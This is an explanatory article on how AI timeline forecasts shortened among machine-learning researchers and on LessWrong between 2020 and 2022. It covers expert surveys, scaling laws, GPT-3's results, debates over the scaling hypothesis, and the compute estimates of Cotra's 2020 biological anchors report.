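# The shift toward very short AI timelines among machine-learning researchers and on LessWrong, 2020 to 2022

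## What is an AI timeline, and what did people expect before 2020?

In August 2022 Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote that very short AI timelines had become much more common over the previous two years on LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI risk, and in at least some parts of the machine-learning community. An AI timeline is a person's set of probabilities for when AI of some stated ability will exist. People usually sum it up by one central year, and "very short" here means a year about a decade away or less. Usage has changed, though. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalled that before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people who argued for "short timelines" meant perhaps 10 or 20 years.

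Cotra was giving her impression and had not counted forecasts. Her own central estimate had moved from about 2050 to about 2040, mostly because she now thought that automating AI research would be enough to bring about the rest of the transformation. Since 2040 was still 18 years away, the very short timelines she described were other people's. Whether she was right depends on which people are included and exactly what they were forecasting. It is harder to tell why their timelines shortened, since new evidence and friends' opinions can both have that effect.

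### How to read a timeline

Take an imaginary forecaster who, in 2020, writes down these chances that AI will have changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, or will clearly be able to:

| By the year | Chance |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 6% |
| 2036 | 15% |
| 2040 | 25% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2070 | 70% |
| 2100 | 80% |

The other 20% covers later dates and the possibility that such AI never arrives. The median is 2050, the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. The same person gives a 15% chance by 2036, which is consistent with that median because the 15% is included in the 50% by 2050.

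A second forecaster could have the same 2050 median but give only a 3% chance by 2036. That difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to prepare now. A reader replying to the essay *Enough about AI timelines we already know what we need to* complained that people plan too much around a median year and too little around the whole distribution.

A median also moves as time passes. If 2036 arrives and the AI does not exist, the first forecaster has to drop the 15% assigned to earlier dates and scale up the remaining 85%. Half of that 85% lies before about 2057, so the median moves about seven years later, even though the forecaster has learned only that the early dates were wrong.

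Researchers prefer medians to averages because a few very late answers can greatly raise an average. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. One question was about a single, broadly capable system that could do 99% of the tasks people are paid to do. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such a system within 50 years. The average of the same answers was 106 years, even after the researchers excluded answers beyond 5,000 years, which they took to mean "never".

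### What the forecasts are about

Cotra's forecasts concern transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined the term for Open Philanthropy, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed definition, which an AI system can meet in any of these ways:

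- it can do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that drives such a transition;
- it can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, unaided and at about the cost of employing people;
- it is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Consultants already spoke of AI "transforming" business in the 2010s, but *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) pointed out that such effects fall far short of an industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser (2019) found that most people who encountered the definition underestimated the change in this way. He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and the industrial revolution stood out more than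 the Black Death or either world war. He also wrote that the forecast date is when AI developments more or less lock in the change. The effects may come later, much as most of the industrial revolution's effects came after 1810.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the looser and more popular term. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of terms* defines it as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be less demanding, because a system that only sped up science could qualify while lacking many human abilities. Few writers use AGI with a fixed meaning, and a commenter on the essay *Broad timelines* noted that people have argued for years over whether it already exists.

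Surveys of researchers mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. An early definition was a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The research group AI Impacts adopted a stricter definition for its own surveys, which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *Some survey results* gives part of the reason, a fear that earlier respondents had taken the term to mean a fairly low level of performance.

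The lowest bar belongs to a question on Metaculus, a website where users enter forecasts and the site combines them. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened it on 18 January 2020. In the original wording, *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a single system has to pass four tests:

- hold a typed conversation well enough to win the silver level of the Loebner Prize, a contest based on Turing's imitation test;
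- score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college admission test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play.

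The system must be unified enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem, so four separate programs under one name would not qualify. A typical college-educated person could easily pass all four tests. The tests don't cover running a company or doing research, so a date for this "weak AGI" question is a poor guide to the date of HLMI. In late October 2025, Metaculus users estimated October 2027 for the weak question and June 2033 for a harder companion question on general AI.

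A timeline can depend more on the threshold chosen than on what the forecaster believes about technology. In the 2018 conference survey, the same respondents gave even odds that AI could do half of all paid human tasks within 10 years, 90% of them within 25 years and 99% within 50. Wording also matters. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that in the large 2016 survey of researchers, two questions meant to be logically equivalent drew median answers of 45 and 120 years. A forecast that appears to fall by a decade may therefore reflect only a change in the question.

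### Whose forecasts

Five groups come up again and again in the argument over timelines, and their views have often been far apart.

- Authors at the main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts counts anyone who has published at either as an expert, as Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* explains. This is the broadest group, and the nearest thing to the opinion of the field.
- Staff of the leading laboratories, above all OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, who are trying to build very capable AI and see results before outsiders do. Kahn (2020), in *Inside big tech’s quest for human-level A.I*, described Alphabet and Microsoft investing heavily in that goal, with its date of arrival "anyone's guess".
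- The alignment community, people who work on making advanced AI do what its makers intend. Many of them publish on LessWrong.
- Funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the most important of them for AI.
- Users of forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, who may have no connection with AI at all.

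The groups overlap, so when two of them agree, they may not have reached their views independently. Cotra worked for a funder and published on LessWrong. When Karnofsky formed his view in 2016, he relied most on long technical conversations with three friends who were young researchers, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah. Amodei and Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

A group's expectations also depend on who joins it. Karnofsky worried that the people who answer surveys about advanced AI are unusually enthusiastic about it, and the 2018 survey offers some evidence of this kind of selection. Attendees of a conference on human-level AI gave shorter timelines, with less uncertainty, than attendees of two general AI conferences. The differences between conferences were statistically significant for every forecast.

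### The forecasts of 2016 to early 2020

Most of the progress that impressed these groups came from neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A network's behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is called the training computation, and it grows with the number of parameters and the amount of data. In 2018 Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, plotted the training computation of well-known systems from the previous six years and found that it had doubled every 3.5 months, or grown about tenfold each year.

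In May 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%. He conceded that he could not fully show his reasoning, because it rested on many undocumented conversations. The date his estimate implies, 2036, has stayed in use as a checkpoint. Cotra reported her own probabilities for it to test his claim.

Shorter forecasts spread the following year. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that was early to work on AI risk, wrote in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that AlphaGo went from losing to the weakest professionals to dominating the best within months, using known techniques and plenty of computation. This lowered the staff's estimate of how many new ideas AI would need to rival people in other areas.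 They also pointed to the money and talent entering the field, and to several top laboratories having made AGI their stated goal. Research staff gave a "moderately higher" probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier, but their combined estimate still left a medium-to-high probability that it would not exist by then.

In 2017, the philosopher Toby Ord ran an exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on large-scale risks, in which well-known members of staff each drew a curve of their probabilities for AGI over time. Ord published the medians years later, during a dispute over how effective altruists had judged timelines. They were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value was 2034, then 17 years away. Nobody saw anyone else's curve, but colleagues who discuss a subject every week are hardly independent judges of it.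 Eight people at one institute are also a very small sample, and their answers spanned 55 years.

One participant in the dispute called that period the "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017". Another, who remembered it, thought the main push came from a couple of leading safety researchers who argued that AGI was five years away. These researchers already expected progress to come mainly from making systems bigger. AGI had not arrived by the end of 2022. People disagree about how widely short timelines spread at the time, and one person who attended an AI strategy event around the turn of 2018 did not recall them being particularly common there.

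The LessWrong post *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)* (Raemon, 2018) describes its author's move within two years from a timeline of "anywhere from 25-100 years" to one in which ten years seemed plausible and thirty quite likely. Raemon cited AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games, and how quickly programs went from below human level to far above it. Raemon also wrote that an embarrassing share of the new estimate came from what respected acquaintances seemed to think. Raemon was already concerned that those people might be in a "runaway information cascade", where each person takes the others' belief as evidence and so adds to its apparent support.

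*Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) argued against the claim, then made by some people on LessWrong and in effective altruism, that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. If the claim were true, it said, ground-breaking results should have been appearing all the time, but it found nothing comparable to AlphaGo in the two and a half years since the match. It also argued that ignorance did not justify 10%, because anyone who gave every unknown catastrophe or invention a 10% chance per decade would end up almost certain that something extraordinary was about to happen. The essay put the chance of AGI within ten years at 1 to 2%, and reported that machine-learning researchers mostly dismissed short timelines without engaging with them. A reader named Matthew replied that the chance was at least 20% by 2030, because intelligence "scales with computation" and spending on computation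 would keep rising. The disagreement was about whether more computation would bring the missing abilities or whether coordinating many skills was a separate and harder problem, and nothing available at the time could settle it.

*The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) reported in February 2020 that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half the lab bet it was likely within 15 years. The vote is looser evidence than a survey, because the staff treated it mostly as a fun way to bond and their estimates differed widely. Still, the middle estimate was about 2035, a year away from the Oxford result. Both figures predate GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in mid-2020, so short timelines were not new when it appeared, at least among people who worked on AGI or worried about it. But only one person in eight at Oxford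 had held a median of ten years or less, the kind Cotra saw spreading in 2022.

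## Why did GPT-3 and the scaling laws make advanced AI look closer?

Before 2020, people who expected AGI within 15 or 20 years argued mainly from AlphaGo, rising budgets and their colleagues' opinions. OpenAI then gave them more precise evidence. In January 2020 its researchers published formulas for how a language model's error falls as the model grows. In May they described GPT-3, a model over a hundred times larger than its predecessor, whose error was about as low as the formulas predicted. GPT-3 could also do tasks that nobody had specifically trained it to do. This suggested to many people on LessWrong that advanced AI might need much bigger budgets but few new ideas. However, the formulas didn't predict dates or specific abilities, and people disagreed about how to infer either from a falling error.

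### What the scaling laws predict

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training raises the probabilities it assigns to the tokens that actually come next. Researchers measure its error by the *loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. A model that always gave the right token a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.30, and one that always gave it an 18% chance would have a loss of 1.71. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms.

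Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two were not holding the model back. For the number of parameters, N, the fitted formula is:

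L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The exponent determines how quickly the loss falls. The formulas for data and computation have the same form with different constants.

| What grows tenfold | Exponent | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% |
| Training data | 0.095 | 20% |
| Training computation, used as efficiently as possible | 0.050 | 11% |

In the last row, ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so each tenfold increase cuts the loss by 11%. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million times the computation. The same method gives a prediction for GPT-3, which has 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Since 117^−0.076 is about 0.70, the extra parameters should cut the loss by about 30% if the model has plenty of data and trains until it stops improving.

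These are sharply diminishing returns, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged, but their regularity impressed readers. The trend held as computation increased by a factor of 100 million. The design of the network mattered little by comparison. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. A laboratory could therefore estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it, and could expect an improvement without inventing a new design. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a laboratory with ten times the computing budget should train a model about five times larger on only about twice the data. Other researchers revised this rule in 2022.

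The formulas had no theory behind them, and Kaplan and colleagues warned that this made it hard to know when to trust them. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the cause of the power law as unclear. The trend also has to flatten eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) explains that later researchers added a constant to the formula to account for the loss that will always remain.

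Kaplan and colleagues estimated where their own laws would break down. At large enough scales, the formula for computation predicts a lower loss than the formula for data allows. The two predictions meet at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, or FLOP), with a model of about a trillion parameters and a loss of about 1.7. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

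Some professional AI forecasters knew of this work early. The paper's acknowledgements thank Ajeya Cotra and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, among others, for discussions and comments on drafts.

### What GPT-3 added

Brown, Mann and colleagues trained eight models of the same basic design for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), ranging from 125 million parameters to 175 billion for GPT-3, the largest. Over another two orders of magnitude of computation, the models' losses stayed close to the curve that Kaplan and colleagues had predicted. This was a real test because the prediction came before the result, but it stayed within the range where Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to hold. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a little over a third of the computation at which they estimated the formulas would break down.

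The more surprising result was that GPT-3 could do some new tasks after reading a few solved examples, typically 10 to 100, in its prompt, the text the model reads before it continues. The usual method at the time was fine-tuning, in which researchers adjust a trained model's parameters on thousands of examples of one task. With GPT-3, the parameters do not change. The prompt might show scrambled words such as "lyinevitab", each with its solution, and end with a new scrambled word. GPT-3 solved about 38% of these. GPT-2 had shown a weaker version of the same ability, scoring 4% on a set of factual questions called Natural Questions, where GPT-3 scored 30%.

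Arithmetic was the clearest case of an ability appearing suddenly. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of two-digit additions and subtractions and less than 10% of every harder type of problem. GPT-3 got 100% on two-digit addition, 80% on three-digit addition and 94% on three-digit subtraction. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions they had tested and found only 17, so memorisation can't explain much of the result. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

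Other results were easier to compare with human performance. GPT-3 answered 65% of a set of old SAT analogy questions correctly, while college applicants averaged 57%. When about 80 Americans tried to tell its short news articles from real ones, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. But GPT-3 could not reverse the letters of a word, and it did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

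*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that researchers who discussed GPT-3 soon after its release found it remarkable that its abilities came just from enlarging the model and its training data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

### The scaling hypothesis

In 2020, the independent writer Gwern Branwen turned these results into an argument about AGI in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that general intelligence needs only simple neural networks trained on varied enough data at a large enough scale. Branwen had been very sceptical of it when he first became interested in AI in 2004, but he now wrote that its supporters had been right.

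His argument starts from the fact that GPT-3 stayed on the scaling trend. Several large models released before it had given him the impression that returns were already shrinking, and he had thought further growth might be hard to justify by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had nearly twice that many.

Branwen then pointed out that OpenAI had not designed GPT-3 to learn from examples. It had trained the model only to predict text, and the ability appeared as its models got larger. He explained this by describing what a model has to learn as its loss, measured in bits per character, falls. A program that guesses characters at random has a loss of 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is brings the loss down to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation brings it to 3 or 4. Sentences begin to make sense at about 2 bits, and people score about 0.7.

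Most of the reduction in loss therefore comes from simple skills, and the skills left to learn are hard. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" would lower the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, because the choice comes up rarely. Knowing that ice cream in a freezer does not melt would lower it even less. A model that keeps improving must eventually learn such things, because nothing easier is left to learn. On this view, the last small reductions in loss require the most understanding, so a modest fall in loss could greatly change what the model can do.

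Branwen expected models 100 to 1,000 times larger than GPT-3, because the method worked and governments and large companies could easily afford to extend it. He put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, roughly a ten-thousandth of the cost of the Manhattan Project. Training used only about twice as much computation as one estimate for AlphaGo Zero. He thought that models with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million, even if hardware became no cheaper.

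He was much less sure who would build them. In his account, DeepMind believed that AGI required the right algorithm for each major function of the brain, and would spend another decade or two finding them one at a time. He thought Google's other AI laboratory, Google Brain, was too focused on practical products, and that only OpenAI had bet on scale. In late October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, he noted that no other organisation had trained a comparable model larger than Turing-NLG, a 17-billion-parameter Microsoft system that predated GPT-3.

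Branwen based the essay's dates on a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, not on the scaling laws. In 1998 Moravec had extrapolated hardware prices and concluded that affordable computers able to rival a human brain would arrive in the 2020s. Branwen thought GPT-3 had appeared roughly on Moravec's schedule.

The idea that perfect text prediction requires intelligence had never convinced him by itself, because reaching a low enough loss might take more text than exists, or impossibly large networks. GPT-3's performance changed his mind, but he acknowledged that he did not know what abilities a further 30% fall in loss would bring, and that he knew of nobody who did.

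Branwen's essay overstated how far the loss had fallen from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He wrote that it had halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was about a quarter, close to what the scaling laws predicted. The smaller fall makes the gain in abilities look more impressive. The further 30% fall he asked about would have been a slightly bigger step than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and by his extrapolation it would have taken about 1,000 times GPT-3's computation.

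### How fast could spending rise?

In *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (July 2020), Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, made the argument about cost more urgent. He defined an overhang as a period when people could build transformative AI but have not, because nobody has realised it is possible. When somebody does realise, the resulting system is far more capable than anyone expected. Jones worried that the world was in such a period. He thought GPT-3 had obvious and immediate economic value, and that this would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months.

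Google could afford to spend a hundred times as much on a model as GPT-3 had cost. By Branwen's estimate, that would be $500 million. Google spent about $30 billion a year on research and development, according to Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (December 2020), which examined the prospects for larger models.

A jump in spending matters for timelines because waiting for cheaper hardware takes much longer. Finnveden cited Cotra's best guess that the price of computation would fall tenfold every eight or nine years. At that rate, a laboratory with a fixed budget would wait 16 to 18 years for a hundredfold increase. A company willing to pay 100 times more could have it as soon as it built the data centre. Anyone who had assumed steady budgets could reasonably shorten their timeline by a decade or more on this point alone. But a company can do this only once, because another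 hundredfold increase would cost $50 billion, more than Google's entire research budget at the time.

Jones had shown that companies could afford such projects, but not that they would start them. Google had invented the transformer, the type of network GPT-3 uses, and had the money and hardware to build something similar, but had not done so. Branwen thought Google lacked conviction. It may also have doubted that the product would repay the cost. Nine months after Jones's post, no company had announced a project using close to 100 times GPT-3's computation, and Jones by then considered the post rather shrill.

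### From loss to test scores

Larger models would bring AGI closer only if they could do more. Finnveden tried to estimate how much more, using the GPT-3 paper's results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems used to compare AI systems.

He worked in four steps:

1. He took the scores of all eight models and rescaled them so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the best possible result. He then averaged them within categories such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic.
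2. He plotted the scores against each model's loss. Plotting them against size would have been misleading, because OpenAI had trained every model on the same 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed.
3. He extended the trend to lower losses in two ways, with a straight line and with an S-shaped curve that flattens near the top. He thought that the S-curve was the more sensible middle guess.
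4. He used one of the formulas from Kaplan and colleagues to work out the parameters, data and computation each loss would require, and converted the computation into dollars at 2020 prices.

The method assumes that two models with the same loss will do about equally well on the tests, even if one is small and trained on a lot of data and the other is large and trained on little. Finnveden was comfortable with this assumption, but he stressed that the extrapolation became less reliable the further it went.

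GPT-3 was on trend here too. Scores in very different categories rose at similar rates as the loss fell. Arithmetic and unscrambling words were exceptions, with no progress at first and then very rapid progress. Finnveden thought this was because those tasks are so narrow that a model that finds the trick can suddenly do nearly all the problems. He concluded that scaling alone was less likely than he had thought to produce a great surprise or to stop working suddenly.

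Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least three orders of magnitude more computation than GPT-3, which would cost about $1 billion. (His price for computation implies that GPT-3 cost little more than $1 million, well below Branwen's figure.) He thought models would more likely than not reach such scores with five or six orders of magnitude more, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better algorithms might reduce this to $10 billion to $100 billion, after allowing for problems such as a shortage of text. Five to ten years of cheaper hardware might bring it down to $1 billion to $10 billion. A large company could then afford to reach near-perfect scores sometime between about 2025 and 2030.

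Finnveden expected such a model to be more than good enough to automate customer service, routine assistant work and parts of research assistance, although putting it to use could take years. He did not equate this with transformative AI, and thought the model probably could not automate most of the economy. The benchmarks mostly involve short texts and quick answers, and he thought they gave little evidence of whether a model could carry out a long plan or come up with a new scientific idea. He also warned that models often do well on a benchmark by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, without the reasoning a person would use. His estimates were consistent with Cotra's draft forecast, which relies on comparisons with the brain, but he counted this as only some evidence that her figures were about right.

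### Does a lower loss bring the abilities that matter?

Many researchers were unimpressed by GPT-3 at first, and its benchmark results gave them good reason. OpenAI had enlarged its model more than a hundredfold, at great expense, but GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a standard collection of language tests, when given 32 examples per task. That was well below the best fine-tuned system, which scored 89.0, and close to the 69.0 scored by BERT-Large, an ordinary fine-tuned model that was two years older and about 500 times smaller.

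In an early post, the blogger nostalgebraist called the GPT-3 report "a disappointing paper". He later explained that he had meant the paper, not the model. He thought the published scores were a poor guide to GPT-3's real abilities because prompting is such an unreliable way to find out what a model can do. Supporters of scaling partly agreed. Branwen blamed bad prompts for some of the low scores, and said that no one would have expected GPT-3's creative writing from the standard benchmarks. Finnveden also thought the scores made the model look less impressive than it was. BERT-Large also had a large advantage over GPT-3 because its parameters, unlike GPT-3's, were adjusted for each test.

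A more serious objection came a year later. nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, broke the case for reaching AGI by scaling into four claims:

- more computation and data will keep lowering the loss, with no new ideas needed;
- this could continue until only the real unpredictability of text remains;
- a model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities;
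- models become smarter quickly enough, as the loss falls, for this to matter at sizes people can afford.

He accepted the first three and rejected the last. Even if a large enough model would be an AGI, it might need ten times as much computation as GPT-3, or 10^100 times as much. The abilities people care about could all come from a final reduction in loss too small for any practical test to detect. If reasoning contributes almost nothing to the average loss, as Branwen himself had observed, a model can lower its loss for a very long time without getting much better at reasoning.

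The main evidence that models were becoming smarter fast enough for short timelines was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, and nostalgebraist thought people had accepted it too easily. When a larger model does better with a prompt, it may be better at the task, or it may only be better at identifying which task the user wants. For example, GPT-3 cannot have learned French from a few dozen sentence pairs in a prompt. Experiments by another writer, janus, suggested that the pairs mainly showed that the task was translation, and that the model had already learned French in training. Nostalgebraist had read tens of thousands of samples from models of different sizes, and the larger ones seemed to him to write for longer before producing nonsense, but not to have any fundamentally new strength. He predicted that future models would be very useful and would automate routine language work, but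 would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not.

Some of the evidence available in 2021 counted against him, though it did not settle the matter. He admitted that GPT-3's arithmetic was a sudden improvement of the kind he thought models did not make. By the time he published the essay in November 2021, as an unfinished draft from July, he no longer endorsed all of it. One of the notes he added concerned BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests whose organisers had shown early results for four tasks. Performance on two of them improved abruptly in models with about 100 billion parameters. He also withdrew his claim that nobody knew how to measure such models properly, because a paper from March 2021 had described a better method. Finnveden's analysis is evidence against him too, since scores in most categories had risen steadily across models that people could afford to train.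 Neither side had any measurements for long plans and original research, where a lack of progress would have mattered most.

Kaplan and colleagues had anticipated part of this dispute, writing that researchers still needed to find out whether a lower loss led to better performance on useful tasks, and that a smooth fall in loss could hide sudden changes in ability. They compared the fall in loss to economic growth, which looks smooth in total and doesn't show which inventions produced it. So a forecaster can't use the smooth curve to predict a sudden arrival of dangerous abilities or to rule one out.

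The scaling laws supported only the claim that loss would keep falling over the range OpenAI had tested. Finnveden's curves, based on eight models, extended that claim to benchmark scores. To estimate when AGI would arrive, people also had to judge how much companies would spend, how quickly hardware and algorithms would improve, and how low the loss had to go. Those judgements varied so much that two people could accept every measurement OpenAI published and still hold timelines decades apart.

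### Opinion by May 2022

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written for the second anniversary of GPT-3, Branwen recalled that the GPT-3 paper had appeared to "no fanfare and much scoffing" in May 2020, and that people had thought it absurd to train such a large model for moderate gains. By his account, half a year later the paper had won a best-paper award, the model's writing had amazed people for months, and researchers were saying they had expected the result all along.

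By May 2022 several organisations had built their own equivalents of GPT-3, and Facebook was releasing one publicly. DeepMind and Google Brain, which he had criticised in 2020 for not believing in scale, now prioritised it. Critics who had once said that scaling would not work now told him that it obviously worked and was mere engineering, or that it was making research less creative. He also mentioned "all those 2029 AGI forecasts" in passing, as though his readers already knew about them.

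Branwen, however, wrote that scaling was still a minority position, that the overwhelming majority of deep-learning researchers had no interest in it, and that many were extremely hostile. If he was right, the leading laboratories had changed their plans much faster than most researchers had changed their views. But he based his account on the papers and online arguments he followed, not on a count of how many researchers held each view. As a committed advocate of scaling, he was also likely to notice hostility to it.

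## What did the 2020 biological anchors report predict, and what did its critics say?

In a draft report posted on LessWrong in September 2020, Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, which could not be determined from the scaling laws. She used biology, chiefly the human brain, to estimate how much computation it would need, then projected when somebody could afford that much. Her forecast was about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median of about 2050. Her best-known critics on LessWrong expected it sooner. They mostly disputed the comparisons with biology, but her least accurate input turned out to be the rate at which algorithms improve, which she had spent the least time on.

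### How the method works

Cotra asked when a project could first afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI model that would count as transformative AI if many copies of it were running. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, worked in four steps:

1. Estimate how many FLOP it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020. The answer is a spread of probabilities over many orders of magnitude.
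2. Project how quickly better algorithms will reduce that requirement.
3. Project the price of computation and the most that anyone would spend on one training run, which together give the computation a project could afford each year.
4. For each year, read off the probability that the requirement is below the affordable amount.

Cotra put most of her work into the first step. Her central estimate was that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. After considering how engineered things usually compare with evolved ones, she assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second, which is three or four words when reading.

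For her main estimates she then multiplied three quantities:

training computation = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points

A network that used this much computation would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She extrapolated from existing models to estimate that it would need roughly 10¹³ data points.

The horizon length is how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to determine whether a change in the model's behaviour helped. Predicting the next word gives this feedback almost at once, while learning how to master a new profession might take months of experience for a single data point. Multiplying the central figures gives 10²⁹ FLOP for each second of horizon, though Cotra's full distributions centre nearer 10³⁰. On that basis, a horizon of half a minute requires about 10³¹ FLOP, one of nine hours about 3 ×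 10³⁴, and one of a year nearly 10³⁸.

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Short horizons might be enough to automate customer service, because the quality of a reply is usually clear before the call ends. She was less sure they would be enough for skills that evolution selected for over whole lifetimes, such as learning efficiently. The people she consulted disagreed about this, which she thought explained much of the difference between their timelines.

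In one of her examples, a fixed share of the training data goes to the quickest skills, the same share of what remains goes to the next quickest, and so on up to skills that take decades. With a share of 80%, the average horizon is 15 minutes. Lowering the share to 20% raises the average to 4.4 years, and training then takes about 150,000 times as much compute.

### The six anchors and their weights

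Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges and added three other comparisons with biology. She weighted each of the six by the probability that it describes the least compute-intensive way to train a transformative model.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³¹ | 20% |
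| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | higher | 10% |

These figures come from the report itself. Some later accounts differ. For example, a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the short horizon 15% and the long one 20%.

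The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does in its first 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, that is 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepMind had already used a tenth of that to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*. Cotra raised the estimate a thousandfold, partly because AI systems learn from far more data than people do. For example, a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text.

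She still found the lifetime anchor hard to believe. AlphaStar's training had cost around $1 million, and if a somewhat larger run could transform the economy, she would have expected a company to have paid for one already. She therefore ruled out requirements below the 10²³ FLOP used to train AlphaStar and reduced the probability of requirements up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This eliminated about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and raised its median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

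For the genome anchor, Cotra replaced the network's parameter count with the 750 million bytes of information in human DNA, and assumed a horizon of one to 32 years. She doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model, but thought the genome might indicate how much of the training data has to involve long horizons.

The evolution anchor counts the computation done by every animal nervous system since the first neurons. Most of those animals were tiny, so Cotra took the average ancestor to be about as complex as a nematode worm. If 10²¹ worms each do 10⁴ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP. One objection was that this covers only the animals' nervous systems and leaves out the computation needed to simulate their environment, which could be far greater.

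### From computation to a date

To turn these requirements into dates, the report projects three trends, which Epoch AI has summarised. The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run rises quickly to $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's economy. Better algorithms halve the computation required every two or three years (three and a half for the lifetime anchor), up to a total reduction of two to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor.

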